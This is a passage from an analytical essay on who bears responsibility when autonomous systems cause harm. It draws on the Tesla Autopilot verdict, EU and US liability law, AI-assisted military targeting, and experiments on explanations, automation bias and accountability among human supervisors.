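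McGee had already settled with the victims, so Tesla was the only defendant at the trial. The victims argued that the car was defective because it lacked software to block Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. On 1 August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. According to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025), the jury could award punitive damages only on clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence.

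| | Total the jury set | What Tesla must pay |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for Benavides Leon's death | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Compensation for Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |

The verdict against Tesla totals about $243 million. Judge Beth Bloom upheld it in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supported" it (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to reverse the judgment, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The cut would leave about $128 million in punitive damages. The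 U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), still listed the appeal as pending in August.

The best case for Tesla is in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which other business groups joined. Florida law judges a product by the technology of its time, and the brief says that the victims identified no car from 2019 that would have prevented the crash. It adds that braking for objects outside the lane would cause false alarms and perhaps other collisions. The victims' experts conceded that McGee might have been distracted even without Autopilot.

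These points are stronger against the claim about the missing brakes than against the claim about the missing limits on where drivers could use Autopilot. Tesla's manual already said which roads were suitable, so enforcing those limits needed no new judgment about safety. Tesla also had a record of this driver's repeated inattention, so the danger was more specific than distracted driving in general. Both sides agreed that McGee was better placed than Tesla to avoid the crash in the last five seconds, but Tesla was well placed to act during the three months before that.

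Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) suggests that the case should warn the company that blaming the driver may no longer persuade juries. That defense partly persuaded this jury, which assigned the driver, McGee, twice Tesla's share of the fault. Awad and colleagues feared that jurors would be lenient with manufacturers when driver and machine both fail. The split of fault fits that concern, but the punitive damages do not. Unlike most participants in vignette studies, these jurors also heard about the manufacturer's conduct before the crash.

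### When the supervisor's mistake does not reduce the bill

Tesla owes only a third of the compensation because the jury blamed the driver for the rest. European law will treat the victims differently. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the revised Product Liability Directive, says that a maker's liability does not shrink because a third party's act or omission also contributed to the damage. On the Florida jury's figures, a maker would owe the victims all $129 million in compensation, and could then try to recover part of it from the driver under national law. (European courts would probably value the losses at much less, and the directive provides no punitive damages.)

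If the supervisor is injured and was at fault, a court may reduce the maker's liability. A driver who looks away and is injured in his own car could lose some of his compensation, while a pedestrian hit by the same car would not.

The directive covers products that companies put on the market after 8 December 2026, and it explicitly includes software. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. Suppose a drone sold in 2027 lands on a cyclist. She must prove that the drone was defective, that she was injured and that the defect caused the injury, but she doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless.

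The drone's software may be too complicated for her to analyse, so the directive makes her claim easier to prove. Once she has shown that her claim is plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, if necessary in an easily understood form. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the drone was defective. The court must also presume a defect, or the causal link, if she shows that it is likely but faces excessive technical difficulty in proving it. The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

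The directive addresses part of Matthias's worry about machines that learn. In deciding whether a product is defective, a court must consider the product's ability to keep learning after the sale. A maker can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if it came from software, or a missing safety update, that was still under the maker's control. The maker is also not liable if the state of scientific knowledge made the defect impossible to discover, a defence that fits Matthias's rover well. The directive allows but does not require countries to set up compensation schemes for such cases.

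Employed supervisors aren't liable under the directive, though a victim can still sue them for negligence under national law. Deployers usually aren't liable under it either, but a delivery company counts as the drone's manufacturer if it built the drone for its own use, or if it substantially modified one and put it into service. If the company bought an ordinary drone and gave the supervisor no training, the cyclist has to rely on national law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

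### Duties before anything goes wrong

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) deals with the supervisor's working conditions. It applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The Act does not cover armed forces, and cars and aircraft mainly fall under their own safety rules, so the typical supervisor under the Act is closer to Zeiser's recruiter, Susan, than to a drone pilot.

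Three articles matter most for Susan. Article 14 requires the maker to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The design must enable Susan to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, and disregard or stop the system. Article 13 requires the maker to give deployers enough information to interpret the output, including instructions that cover the system's accuracy, foreseeable risks and oversight arrangements. Article 26 requires Susan's employer to follow those instructions, monitor how the system works, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

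These duties fall on the companies, not on Susan personally, and the fines for breaking them can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The duties correspond closely to Sterz and colleagues' conditions of causal power and epistemic access. They are weakest on attention, because an employer can teach Susan about automation bias in a training course, but this does not guarantee that she will notice mistakes.

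None of the three articles binds anyone yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) calls the delay to the high-risk rules the most significant change. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new timetable covers the part of the Act that contains all of these duties. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as Susan's and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products (Danish Standards, *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*). The delay is partly meant to give companies time to obtain the technical standards they need to comply.

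### American law and software that acts alone

The United States has no general federal law on who is liable for an autonomous agent. Courts and state legislatures mostly treat the agent as a tool and look for the person or company responsible for it.

Contracts are the simplest example. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. Under it, two software agents can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what they did. A shop whose purchasing software orders too many bicycles cannot escape the order merely because no employee reviewed it.

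California has gone furthest towards ruling out the responsibility gap as a defence in injury cases. Since January 2026, its Assembly Bill 316 has prevented anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was at fault. The statute blocks the last step of Matthias's argument, but the parties can still dispute the first two. From July 2026, California also let police send notices of traffic violations to the manufacturers of driverless cars, because there is no driver to ticket.

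The maker can also be liable for doing the deployer's job. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a rejected job applicant claims that Workday's screening software discriminates. In 2024 a federal judge in California allowed his claims to proceed on the theory that employers had delegated the job of rejecting applicants to Workday. The judge declined to treat decisions by software differently from decisions by people because doing so could undermine the law against discrimination. She did not find that Workday had discriminated.

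### Doctors who reject the machine's advice

In medicine the supervisor is usually a doctor with a professional duty of care, and in the United States a jury may decide whether the doctor met it. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested how jurors might react to advice from an AI. About 2,000 American adults read about a doctor who chose a drug dosage that harmed the patient. The AI had recommended either the standard dosage or an unusual one, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected its advice.

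Participants judged doctors more reasonable when they accepted an AI's advice to give standard care than when they rejected it. When the AI recommended unusual care, doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard care gained no similar advantage. Participants seem to have considered both ordinary practice and the AI's advice.

Radiologists face a harder version of this problem, because the image remains available and jurors know what the doctor missed. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) told 652 people about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed and 682 about one who missed lung cancer, and asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table gives the percentage who said no, and so sided with the patient.

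| What the AI did | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| There was no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| It missed the problem too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| It found the problem | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Overruling a correct AI hurt the radiologist, but agreeing with a mistaken one did not clearly protect the radiologist. The second finding is less certain because each version had only about 130 readers, too few to reliably detect a small benefit.

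Other participants also learned how often the AI was wrong. In the brain-bleed case, when the AI had flagged the bleed, the share siding with the patient fell from 73% to 49% if people read that half of the AI's positive findings were false alarms. When the AI had missed the bleed too, the share fell from 50% to 34% if people read that only 1% of its all-clears were wrong. The error rates made less difference in the cancer case.

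These participants read a short summary and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses, deliberate together and may also be able to blame a hospital or a software company. Even so, the pattern could change what doctors do. A radiologist who expects to be sued for ignoring a correct alarm has a reason to order another scan after every alarm, including the many false ones. A doctor who always defers to the machine in this way no longer checks it independently.

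### Human judgment over force

Defense Department Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023, is the American rule on autonomous weapons. Douer and Meyer criticise its requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment". The directive does not specify the appropriate level or require a person to approve each attack. It requires senior officials to review certain weapons before development and use, and makes the people who authorise or operate them responsible for following the law of war.

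The directive mainly covers weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves. Much military AI instead helps people choose targets, so a human decision is part of the process from the start. The American military used one such system, Palantir's Maven, in the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. It helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, on average one every 86 seconds, although many people could work on targets at once.

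One American strike hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed about 120 children. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) describes press reports in which American officials blamed ignored warnings, outdated intelligence and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026). Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude model at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

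The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. The public therefore does not know whether Maven suggested the school as a target, what the person who approved the strike could see, or whether the warnings reached that person. Outdated intelligence could have misled a human planner without any AI. Even then, the software may have contributed by speeding up the work until nobody had time to check. Like Sparrow's pilot, whoever made the final decision may have had control but too little knowledge.

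### Does requiring a supervisor protect the public?

Legislators often require a human supervisor as a safeguard against mistakes by machines. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) reviews 41 such policies and argues that people mostly cannot do the oversight required of them. As a result, he says, the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and software companies pass responsibility to front-line staff.

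Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) are less dismissive in *Humans in the Loop*. They note that a human can serve many purposes, such as correcting errors, treating people with dignity, slowing a process down or taking the blame. A law is unlikely to achieve its purpose for the human unless it specifies what that purpose is. They also warn that a person and a machine together won't necessarily combine the strengths of both, and can fail in ways that neither would alone.

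The road cases partly support both sides. An attentive driver could probably have prevented or softened both Uber's crash in Tempe and Tesla's in Key Largo. But each company relied on attention that the person in the seat did not give, and Tesla had 23 warnings that this was happening. A rule that only requires a person to be in the seat does not ensure that they pay attention.

Green would require agencies to show evidence that people can oversee a particular algorithm before using it, and then to give the public a say. This seems right for any deployer, and it is stricter than current law. The EU's AI Act comes closest. It requires effective oversight by trained people with real authority, but it doesn't require the deployer to measure how many errors those people catch. The British Act requires less of the supervisor.

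The rules on who pays compensation partly determine whether supervisors are, as critics charge, mainly there to take the blame. In Florida, every percentage point of fault that jurors assign to the driver reduces Tesla's share of the compensation, which gives a maker a reason to stress the driver's duties. Under the European directive, the maker owes the victim the same amount whatever the supervisor did, so blaming a powerless supervisor protects the maker much less. Neither rule protects the supervisor from prosecution, or from a deployer that wants to dismiss someone after an accident.

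Even this financial pressure is absent in war. The Federal Tort Claims Act, the main law under which people can sue the American government for negligence, excludes injuries abroad and claims arising from combat. Families in Minab therefore have no ordinary way to make a court examine what the human supervisor knew, so they depend on the Pentagon to publish its own investigation.

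## How explanations change who is responsible

A supervisor has an excuse if they could not have known that an agent was about to do harm. Many researchers in explainable AI hope to remove that excuse by telling supervisors why the agent acts as it does, so that someone can properly answer for the result. Critics expect the agent's makers to use the same explanations to shift blame to others.

### The argument from knowledge

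Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, make the hopeful case with the example of Herbert, a human resources manager. His company uses software to rank applicants for a management job. The software puts April, a Black woman, in last place, perhaps because of her race and gender. Herbert cannot see how it reached this ranking, and he rejects her. The argument runs as follows:

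1. People are morally responsible for a decision only if they know, or are in a position to know, what they are doing and why it matters morally.
2. An opaque agent keeps this knowledge from the person who acts on its output.
3. An explanation supplies the knowledge.
4. So explanations help to close the responsibility gap.

Baum and colleagues add that people are responsible for an action under a particular description. Herbert knows he is rejecting April's application, so he is responsible for that. He may not be responsible for discriminating against her, because he doesn't know he is doing it. If an explanation showed him that her race had lowered her score and he rejected her anyway, he would be responsible for the discrimination too.

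Baum and colleagues give two reasons for wanting someone to be responsible. A person who may face blame has a motive to decide carefully. April also has a claim to justice that Berta, the victim of a natural disaster, does not have, because people set up and used the system that harmed April. They doubt that the maker can always be the one responsible, because even the least biased software that anyone could build might treat a few applicants unfairly, and its makers may then have done nothing wrong. They would therefore often leave the final decision to a person, who needs an explanation when making it.

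### Testing the steps

Even an unread explanation may remove a supervisor's excuse for not knowing something, because the supervisor was in a position to know it. A deployer who adds an "Explain" button therefore makes the supervisor easier to blame, whether or not the supervisor presses it. Such blame is fair only if the supervisor had the time and training to use the button.

The second step is too general, because an agent's opacity excuses a supervisor only if it hides the fact that makes the decision wrong. If the drone proposes landing on a riverbank where the supervisor can see children playing, the supervisor hardly needs the drone's reasons to know that the decision is wrong. Herbert, by contrast, can't see the problem, because nothing in April's application shows that the software marked her down for her race.

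The third step depends on whether the explanation is accurate. Many tools produce explanations after the agent has decided, by approximating how a complicated model behaved. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) cites the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's criticism of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that mattered most to a model. Such a map could show that the drone relied on one corner of the street without showing what it took that corner to be. According to *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, the benefit of an explanation depends largely on whether it lets people check that the output is correct, and explanations can make people more confident without making them more accurate. A supervisor who acts on a false explanation has a better excuse than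 one who was given no explanation, because the maker's tool misled the first supervisor.

Baum and colleagues favour explanations that give reasons for a recommendation. These help most when the person and the machine disagree because each has only part of the relevant information. Suppose the drone proposes the riverbank because its records show that the place is usually empty on weekdays, but the supervisor knows a festival is being held there today. Once the supervisor learns the drone's reason, they can see that it doesn't hold today. A chart showing that "location history" contributed 40% to the decision would be much less useful.

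Even a true and relevant explanation does not give a supervisor control. Participants in Faas and colleagues' experiment were bound to fail the last emergency, so a perfect explanation would only have told them why. The argument therefore works only if the supervisor can also act on what they learn. Baum and colleagues claim only that having a person in the loop who receives an explanation is one good way to ensure responsibility, and accept that other ways may suit other situations.

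### What the people affected are owed

Coeckelbergh accepts the argument from knowledge, noting that Aristotle's list of things a person may be ignorant of includes the instrument they are using. A judge who relies on a risk score without knowing how the software produced it is ignorant of her instrument. But she also owes the defendant an explanation, and Coeckelbergh treats this obligation as the more important reason for making agents explainable. The software's output should help the judge give that explanation but cannot replace it.

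This makes the task easier in one way, because people who explain their decisions to each other don't list every cause. They choose what the other person wants and needs to know. The injured cyclist has little use for an account of how a neural network works, but she may want to know why the drone came down on her street and whether anyone had considered that she might be there. Coeckelbergh suggests asking people who may be affected by a technology what kind of explanation they want. The supervisor must then be able and willing to answer them, and no software can guarantee this.

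*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, from September 2026, separates this duty to answer from blame. Its main example is the head of a research group whose AI agent handles her correspondence. Over a week, the agent turns down a student's requests for supervision. The student can demand an answer, and the head of the group can argue that the refusals were right, or admit that her instructions were inadequate but say she could not reasonably have known this. She can also deny that the agent caused the problem, or apologise. The question of blame arises only if she can neither justify nor excuse what happened.

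The student is entitled to an answer even if nobody can reconstruct how the agent weighed the requests. On the 2026 account, the head of the group is responsible from the start, and an explanation helps her give a good answer. In Baum and colleagues' argument, by contrast, Herbert may need an explanation before he can deserve blame for discriminating.

The two views are compatible because they concern different senses of responsibility, but they differ on how much an answer achieves. Baum and colleagues think that a victim of discrimination should also be able to resent someone and demand amends from them. That seems right when somebody was at fault. When nobody was, an honest answer may be all that April can fairly demand, and a company should not be able to refuse it on the grounds that its software is opaque. The 2026 paper adds that, in practice, affected people need recognised standing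 and enough resources to press for an answer.

### Seven seconds to choose

Herbert can spend an afternoon on April's application, but the drone supervisor has seven seconds to choose from six actions. Adults read roughly four words a second, so the supervisor could read fewer than 30 words even if they ignored the video and the list of actions. An explanation such as "Car park full, riverbank clear" might help, but a paragraph about the drone's route planning would not.

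The same information can be useful or useless depending on when it arrives:

| When the explanation arrives | What the supervisor can do with it | Effect on responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | Learn how the drone ranks landing sites and object to the ranking | The supervisor and deployer can foresee some kinds of accident |
| With the alarm, 17 seconds before the deadline | Compare it with the video | The supervisor may know enough to deserve blame for a bad choice |
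| With the six actions, 7 seconds before the deadline | Read one line | The supervisor is responsible only for what that line made clear |
| After the landing | Nothing about this landing | An inquiry gets evidence and the cyclist gets an answer |

An explanation that arrives after the landing cannot make the supervisor blameworthy for a choice made without it, though it can reveal existing blame, for example if the log shows that the screen had displayed "person below" for twelve seconds. Investigators who later read a clear account of the drone's reasoning may forget that the supervisor saw only one line of it, so they should establish what was on the screen at each moment, as well as what the drone had computed.

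The deployer can also read the record before the next flight. A deployer who does so and changes nothing can no longer claim that a similar accident was unforeseeable.

David Shoemaker objects that people are not answerable for harm if they had no opportunity at the time to respond to the reasons against their action. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* adopts Kiener's reply that an earlier opportunity to take precautions is enough. The supervisor might, for example, learn how the drone usually behaves before the shift. But the deployer and maker usually had better opportunities, because they decided how long the supervisor would have to respond and what the screen would show. If seven seconds is too short for any useful explanation, the deployer and maker should answer for setting that deadline.

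Baum and colleagues accept that there will sometimes be no time for an "explained handover". If automated cars prove clearly safer than human drivers in some settings, they think it may be right to let the cars drive alone there and tolerate a responsibility gap. They do not extend this exception to lethal autonomous weapons, because they consider the stakes too high.

### When "Why?" comes too late

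Coeckelbergh is sceptical about explanations in fast military systems and high-frequency trading, where decisions come so quickly and in such numbers that "the 'Why?' always comes too late". He asks whether society should allow so much automation there at all. Together with Baum and colleagues' view of lethal weapons, this suggests that armies should not let a weapon attack people when events move too fast for anyone to understand and stop the attack. The conclusion is harder to accept for a system that shoots down incoming missiles, since waiting for a human decision could also kill people.

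Targeting is often slower than missile defence, so an officer may have time to read an explanation, but the explanation may not reveal a mistake in the data. Suppose software recommends bombing a building because a database lists it as a barracks, but the building became a school years ago. An accurate explanation would cite the database entry, and the officer would understand the recommendation without learning that the building is now a school. To be useful, the explanation would have to show the date of the entry. The officer would also need time to check the entry, which the pace of the Maven-assisted strikes in Iran may not have allowed.

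An explanation could even do harm here. An officer who approved the strike after reading a plausible reason would appear to have made an informed decision, and a later inquiry might investigate no further.

### Explanations that move blame

Lima and colleagues make a broader version of this objection. They argue that explanations can shift blame away from makers in two directions.

Explanations can shift responsibility towards the machine. On the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's account, to blame someone is to respond to the reasons they acted on. A system that gives reasons may therefore look like something that can deserve blame, especially if its explanations also make it seem capable and deliberate. Explanations can also shift responsibility towards the people the system judges. A rejected loan applicant might learn from a bank's software that she would have got the loan with more collateral.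 This seems to give her control over the outcome, but she can't act on it if she has no way to get more collateral. If she is rejected again, other people may think she had her chance.

Makers choose what explanations contain, so they can exploit both effects. Lima and colleagues borrow the term "agency laundering" for using an algorithm to distance oneself from a morally suspect decision. They recommend models that people can understand directly, such as a simple linear formula, over explanations added to an opaque model. They also want binding regulation, because they expect companies to offer explanations as a substitute for it.

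The paper says much less about supervisors. It notes only that users may absorb responsibility from designers because they are close to the harmful decision, and it leaves the matter to future research. But the objection seems at least as strong for supervisors as for loan applicants. A supervisor already has a duty to intervene and a button for doing so, so adding explanations makes it look as if they had everything they needed. This would make it easier to treat them as a moral crumple zone, blaming them for failures they had little control over.

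The objection concerns who appears responsible, while Baum and colleagues discuss who is responsible, so it does not refute their argument. A maker who gives a supervisor accurate reasons, enough time and real authority has fairly transferred some responsibility. If the reasons are only for show or arrive too late, the maker has only appeared to transfer it. Courts and investigators can tell these cases apart by testing whether competent supervisors make better decisions with the explanation than without it.

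### Whom people blame when a system explains itself

A year later, three of the same four researchers tested whether explanations shift blame. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three experiments, with 209, 406 and 538 participants. In the first, participants read that a technology firm's AI system had rejected Taylor, who had applied for a job as a junior software developer. Depending on the version, the system gave no explanation, said she lacked experience, or said it had rejected her because she was a woman. Participants then rated how much blame the AI, its developer and the firm deserved, from 0 to 6.

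In the other two experiments, a hospital's AI system classified an emergency patient as not critical. The patient waited eight hours and then either received medication or died. The third experiment added cases in which the AI gave the patient's race as its reason, because doctors have considered race in some real decisions about kidney disease.

Participants agreed that the systems that gave reasons explained their decisions better. But across the three experiments, an ordinary explanation did not change how much they blamed the AI, the developer or the user. A discriminatory explanation raised blame for the developer most and for the user somewhat, but hardly changed blame for the AI. The patient's death affected blame for the hospital most.

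In these results, an explanation did not by itself direct people's blame towards the humans, as hoped, or turn the machine into a scapegoat, as feared. Blame depended on whether the explanation revealed something wrong. Participants who thought it made sense to blame a machine also blamed its developer slightly more, whereas a scapegoat would draw blame away from the developer. Lima and colleagues point out that makers could still protect themselves by designing explanations that hide discrimination.

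The experiments are weaker evidence about supervisors. The AI made the decision alone, so nobody in the stories read its explanation and then failed to intervene. The "user" was a firm or a hospital, and the explanation was a single sentence. Lima and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people blamed a machine's users less when the machine explained its mistake. A fairer test of how people judge the drone supervisor would describe the same crash with and without an explanation on the screen, and vary how long the supervisor had to read it.

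### Used cars and wrong advice

Explanations may also change users' own sense of responsibility. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, June 2026) reports an experiment in which 200 people judged whether each of twelve used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants made a first judgment, received an AI's recommendation and then gave a final answer. Of the 200, 102 also saw how features of the car had influenced the recommendation. The researchers altered some of the input data so that the AI was wrong half the time, and they never told participants how well they were doing.

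The main outcome was how often people gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one, which happened about once per person on average. People corrected a wrong answer by following the AI about 0.6 times each, so following the AI did slightly more harm than good.

After the last car, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI seemed and how far it was responsible for the results. Matschak and colleagues then fitted a model that links these ratings to people's answers. In the model, each link has a coefficient, which is positive if two things tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises, after allowing for the other factors:

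1. **From explanations to transparency.** People who saw explanations found the AI more transparent (0.19).
2. **From transparency to trust and responsibility.** People who found the AI more transparent trusted its competence more (0.80) and gave it more responsibility for the results (0.66).
3. **From trust and responsibility to errors.** People who trusted the AI more took more wrong advice (0.27), and so did people who gave it more responsibility (0.33).
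4. **The two indirect routes.** Multiplying the coefficients along each route gives 0.21 through trust and 0.22 through responsibility, or 0.43 in total.
5. **The direct route.** Among people with similar levels of trust and attributed responsibility, those who found the AI more transparent took less wrong advice (−0.26).
6. **The sum.** The two effects partly cancel out and leave 0.17, so people who found the AI more transparent took more wrong advice overall.

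Statisticians call this competitive mediation, because the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs. Matschak and colleagues' interpretation is plausible. Seeing the AI's reasons might help someone notice that it has overvalued an old car. But those reasons might also make the AI look expert and the decision seem like the AI's own, so the person checks less.

The experiment does not establish this chain of causes. The researchers assigned only the explanations at random, so the later steps rest on correlations between people's ratings and their behaviour. People also gave the ratings after finishing the task, so following the AI may have raised the responsibility rating, rather than the reverse. For example, someone who had switched several answers to match the AI would have good reason to agree with the rated statement "I feel that this outcome is largely due to the AI's estimation".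 The researchers tested a version of the model in which trust and responsibility influence each other, but this does not rule out that behaviour influenced the ratings.

The apparent benefit of transparency is also fragile. Before any adjustment, people who found the AI more transparent took slightly more wrong advice. The benefit appears only after adjusting for trust and responsibility, and it is barely statistically significant. Ratings of transparency and trust were closely correlated (0.77), so few people can have found the AI transparent without also trusting it.

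The randomised comparison supports much weaker conclusions than the model does. Seeing explanations had a correlation of only about 0.10 with both taking wrong advice and giving the AI responsibility. Correlations that small often arise by chance in a sample of 200. The experiment therefore shows that explanations made the AI seem more transparent, but not that they caused more mistakes or moved responsibility to the AI.

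The type of explanation may matter too. A list of features directs the supervisor's attention to how the machine reasoned, while a description of possible consequences directs it to what the supervisor might cause. Describing consequences made people in Verhagen and colleagues' firefighting simulation readier to take over.

Matschak and colleagues asked people about their own decisions, while Lima and colleagues asked observers about someone else's. If both patterns hold for supervisors, an explanation could leave a drone supervisor feeling that the drone made the decision, while the public blamed the supervisor as much as before.

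## How being held responsible changes the use of explanations

An explanation can change how responsible a supervisor is, or feels. Responsibility may also change whether the supervisor looks at the explanation at all. Suppose a delivery company puts an "Explain" button on its drone supervisors' screens and announces that a review board will question them about any landing that goes wrong. The supervisors might respond in at least three ways:

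- **Checking.** A supervisor who has to answer for a landing has more to lose from a mistake, so they read the drone's reasons to find out whether the landing is safe.
- **Building a defence.** They read the reasons to have something to tell the board, perhaps after they have already decided.
- **Avoiding knowledge.** The explanation might reveal a danger that they would then have to act on, so they leave it closed.

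The company could not tell from how often supervisors press the button whether they are checking or building a defence. A supervisor who presses it to look careful may approve exactly the same landings as before.

### Answering for the method or for the result

How supervisors respond probably depends on what they expect the board to ask. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, distinguish outcome accountability, in which people answer mainly for their results, from process accountability, in which they answer mainly for how they reached a decision. Most organisations mix the two. A board is using outcome accountability if it asks only whether the drone hit anyone, and process accountability if it asks what the supervisor looked at before approving the landing.

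In the laboratory experiments that Patil and colleagues review, process accountability usually worked better than outcome accountability. It led people to search for information more thoroughly, judge probabilities more accurately and give up sooner on projects that had already wasted money. One suggested reason is that people who answer for results know they must be right but not how, and the stress makes their thinking more rigid. People who answer for their process can concentrate on deciding well, because they know they will be safe if they can defend how they decided.

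Outcome accountability has a further weakness when failures are rare. If one landing in a thousand is dangerous, a supervisor who approves 500 landings a year without checking them has a 61% chance of encountering no dangerous landings that year. A board that investigates only accidents would then not learn that the supervisor had skipped the checks.

The experiments may overstate how well process accountability would work in a real company. Most of them never told participants what counted as a good method, so participants had to prepare for any question. A company usually has standard procedures, and following them gives employees what Patil and colleagues call "political cover", even if the procedures are bad. Experimenters also often promised the process group an interview about their thinking, while some outcome groups only got a cash bonus. Part of the benefit may therefore have come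 from feeling respected.

*The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) reports that process accountability improved judgments in fairly simple tasks but not in more complex ones. In a forecasting study, *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, people who answered for both their method and their results made more accurate forecasts than those who answered only for their method, and shared knowledge better than those who answered only for their results.

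Process accountability would probably lead supervisors to press the button more often, because a board that treats reading the explanation as part of a proper method gives them a reason to press it every time. Some of those presses would be only to satisfy the board. If the board looks only at results, supervisors have a reason to press the button only when they think it will improve the landing.

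### Do responsible people check more?

Much of the evidence on checking comes from simulated flight. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes a typical task. Students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched several gauges and a map. An automated aid announced events and recommended responses. The students knew that the gauges were always right and that the aid was sometimes wrong, so to verify the aid they had to look at the gauges before following its recommendations.

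In an experiment that did not vary accountability, students with an aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six events that it failed to announce, while students without one missed an average of 0.2 of the same six. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.9 of its six wrong instructions.

The best support for the idea that people check more when they are held responsible comes from a 2000 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. Before a simulated flight, they made some participants responsible for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) reports that these participants verified the automated advice more and made better decisions.

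The result is less clear for professionals. In *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) found that students and commercial pilots who felt accountable for how they worked with the automation verified it more often and made fewer errors. But imposing accountability on the pilots had no significant effect on their performance, and the link appeared only when the researchers compared pilots by how accountable they said they felt. Conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check their instruments, without one causing the other. Airline pilots may also feel so accountable already that being told they are accountable by an experimenter adds little.

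The pilots also tended to remember seeing expected cues that had not been there. An employer who wants to know what supervisors checked should therefore record it at the time rather than ask them afterwards.

Accountability may matter most when a decision aid is poor. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Students made more errors with the worse aid, but this difference disappeared among those the researchers had made accountable. The researchers concluded that accountability protects people from a bad aid. That is plausible, but the difference could also have disappeared because accountable students did worse with the better aid.

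### A warning worked better than a reminder of duty

Kupfer and colleagues' own experiment gave a less encouraging result. They asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to imagine being human resources professionals and choose applicants for two jobs. A dashboard rated the applicants, sometimes incorrectly. Participants could open each applicant's details and the applicant's answers to a chatbot's questions.

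All participants learned how the dashboard worked. One group also learned that similar systems had made errors and that checking the ratings was essential. Another group read that European data protection law required them to verify the ratings and that they were responsible for the decision. The researchers also told this group that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning afterwards, a form of process accountability.

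Participants who read about errors checked more than those who got only the basic information, and they thought their decisions were better. Participants who read about their responsibility did not check more. Across the experiment, participants who checked more also chose more suitable applicants.

Both sets of instructions told people to verify the ratings, so the difference may come from the reason given for verifying them. People who know that a rating may be wrong have reason to expect that checking will find something, while people who know only that they are legally responsible may look for the quickest way to satisfy the law. An employer who wants to prevent social loafing should therefore not rely on a sentence about responsibility in the instructions.

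The experiment is too small to show that such a sentence never works. Each instruction group had about 31 people, so a modest effect could easily have gone unnoticed. *Check the box!* also excluded four people who were unusually quick in both tasks and who may have checked least. Unlike real recruiters, the participants did not risk their jobs by hiring the wrong person.

People may also become more diligent without the team doing better. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, had 40 people manage resources with an agent. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed nobody was collecting data. Those who expected an interview shared more resources with the agent. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, which appears to report the same experiment, adds that they also took more time. But the combined score of person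 and agent did not differ significantly between the groups. The groups also did not differ significantly in how prepared they said they were to justify their decisions, so it is uncertain how accountable the first group felt.

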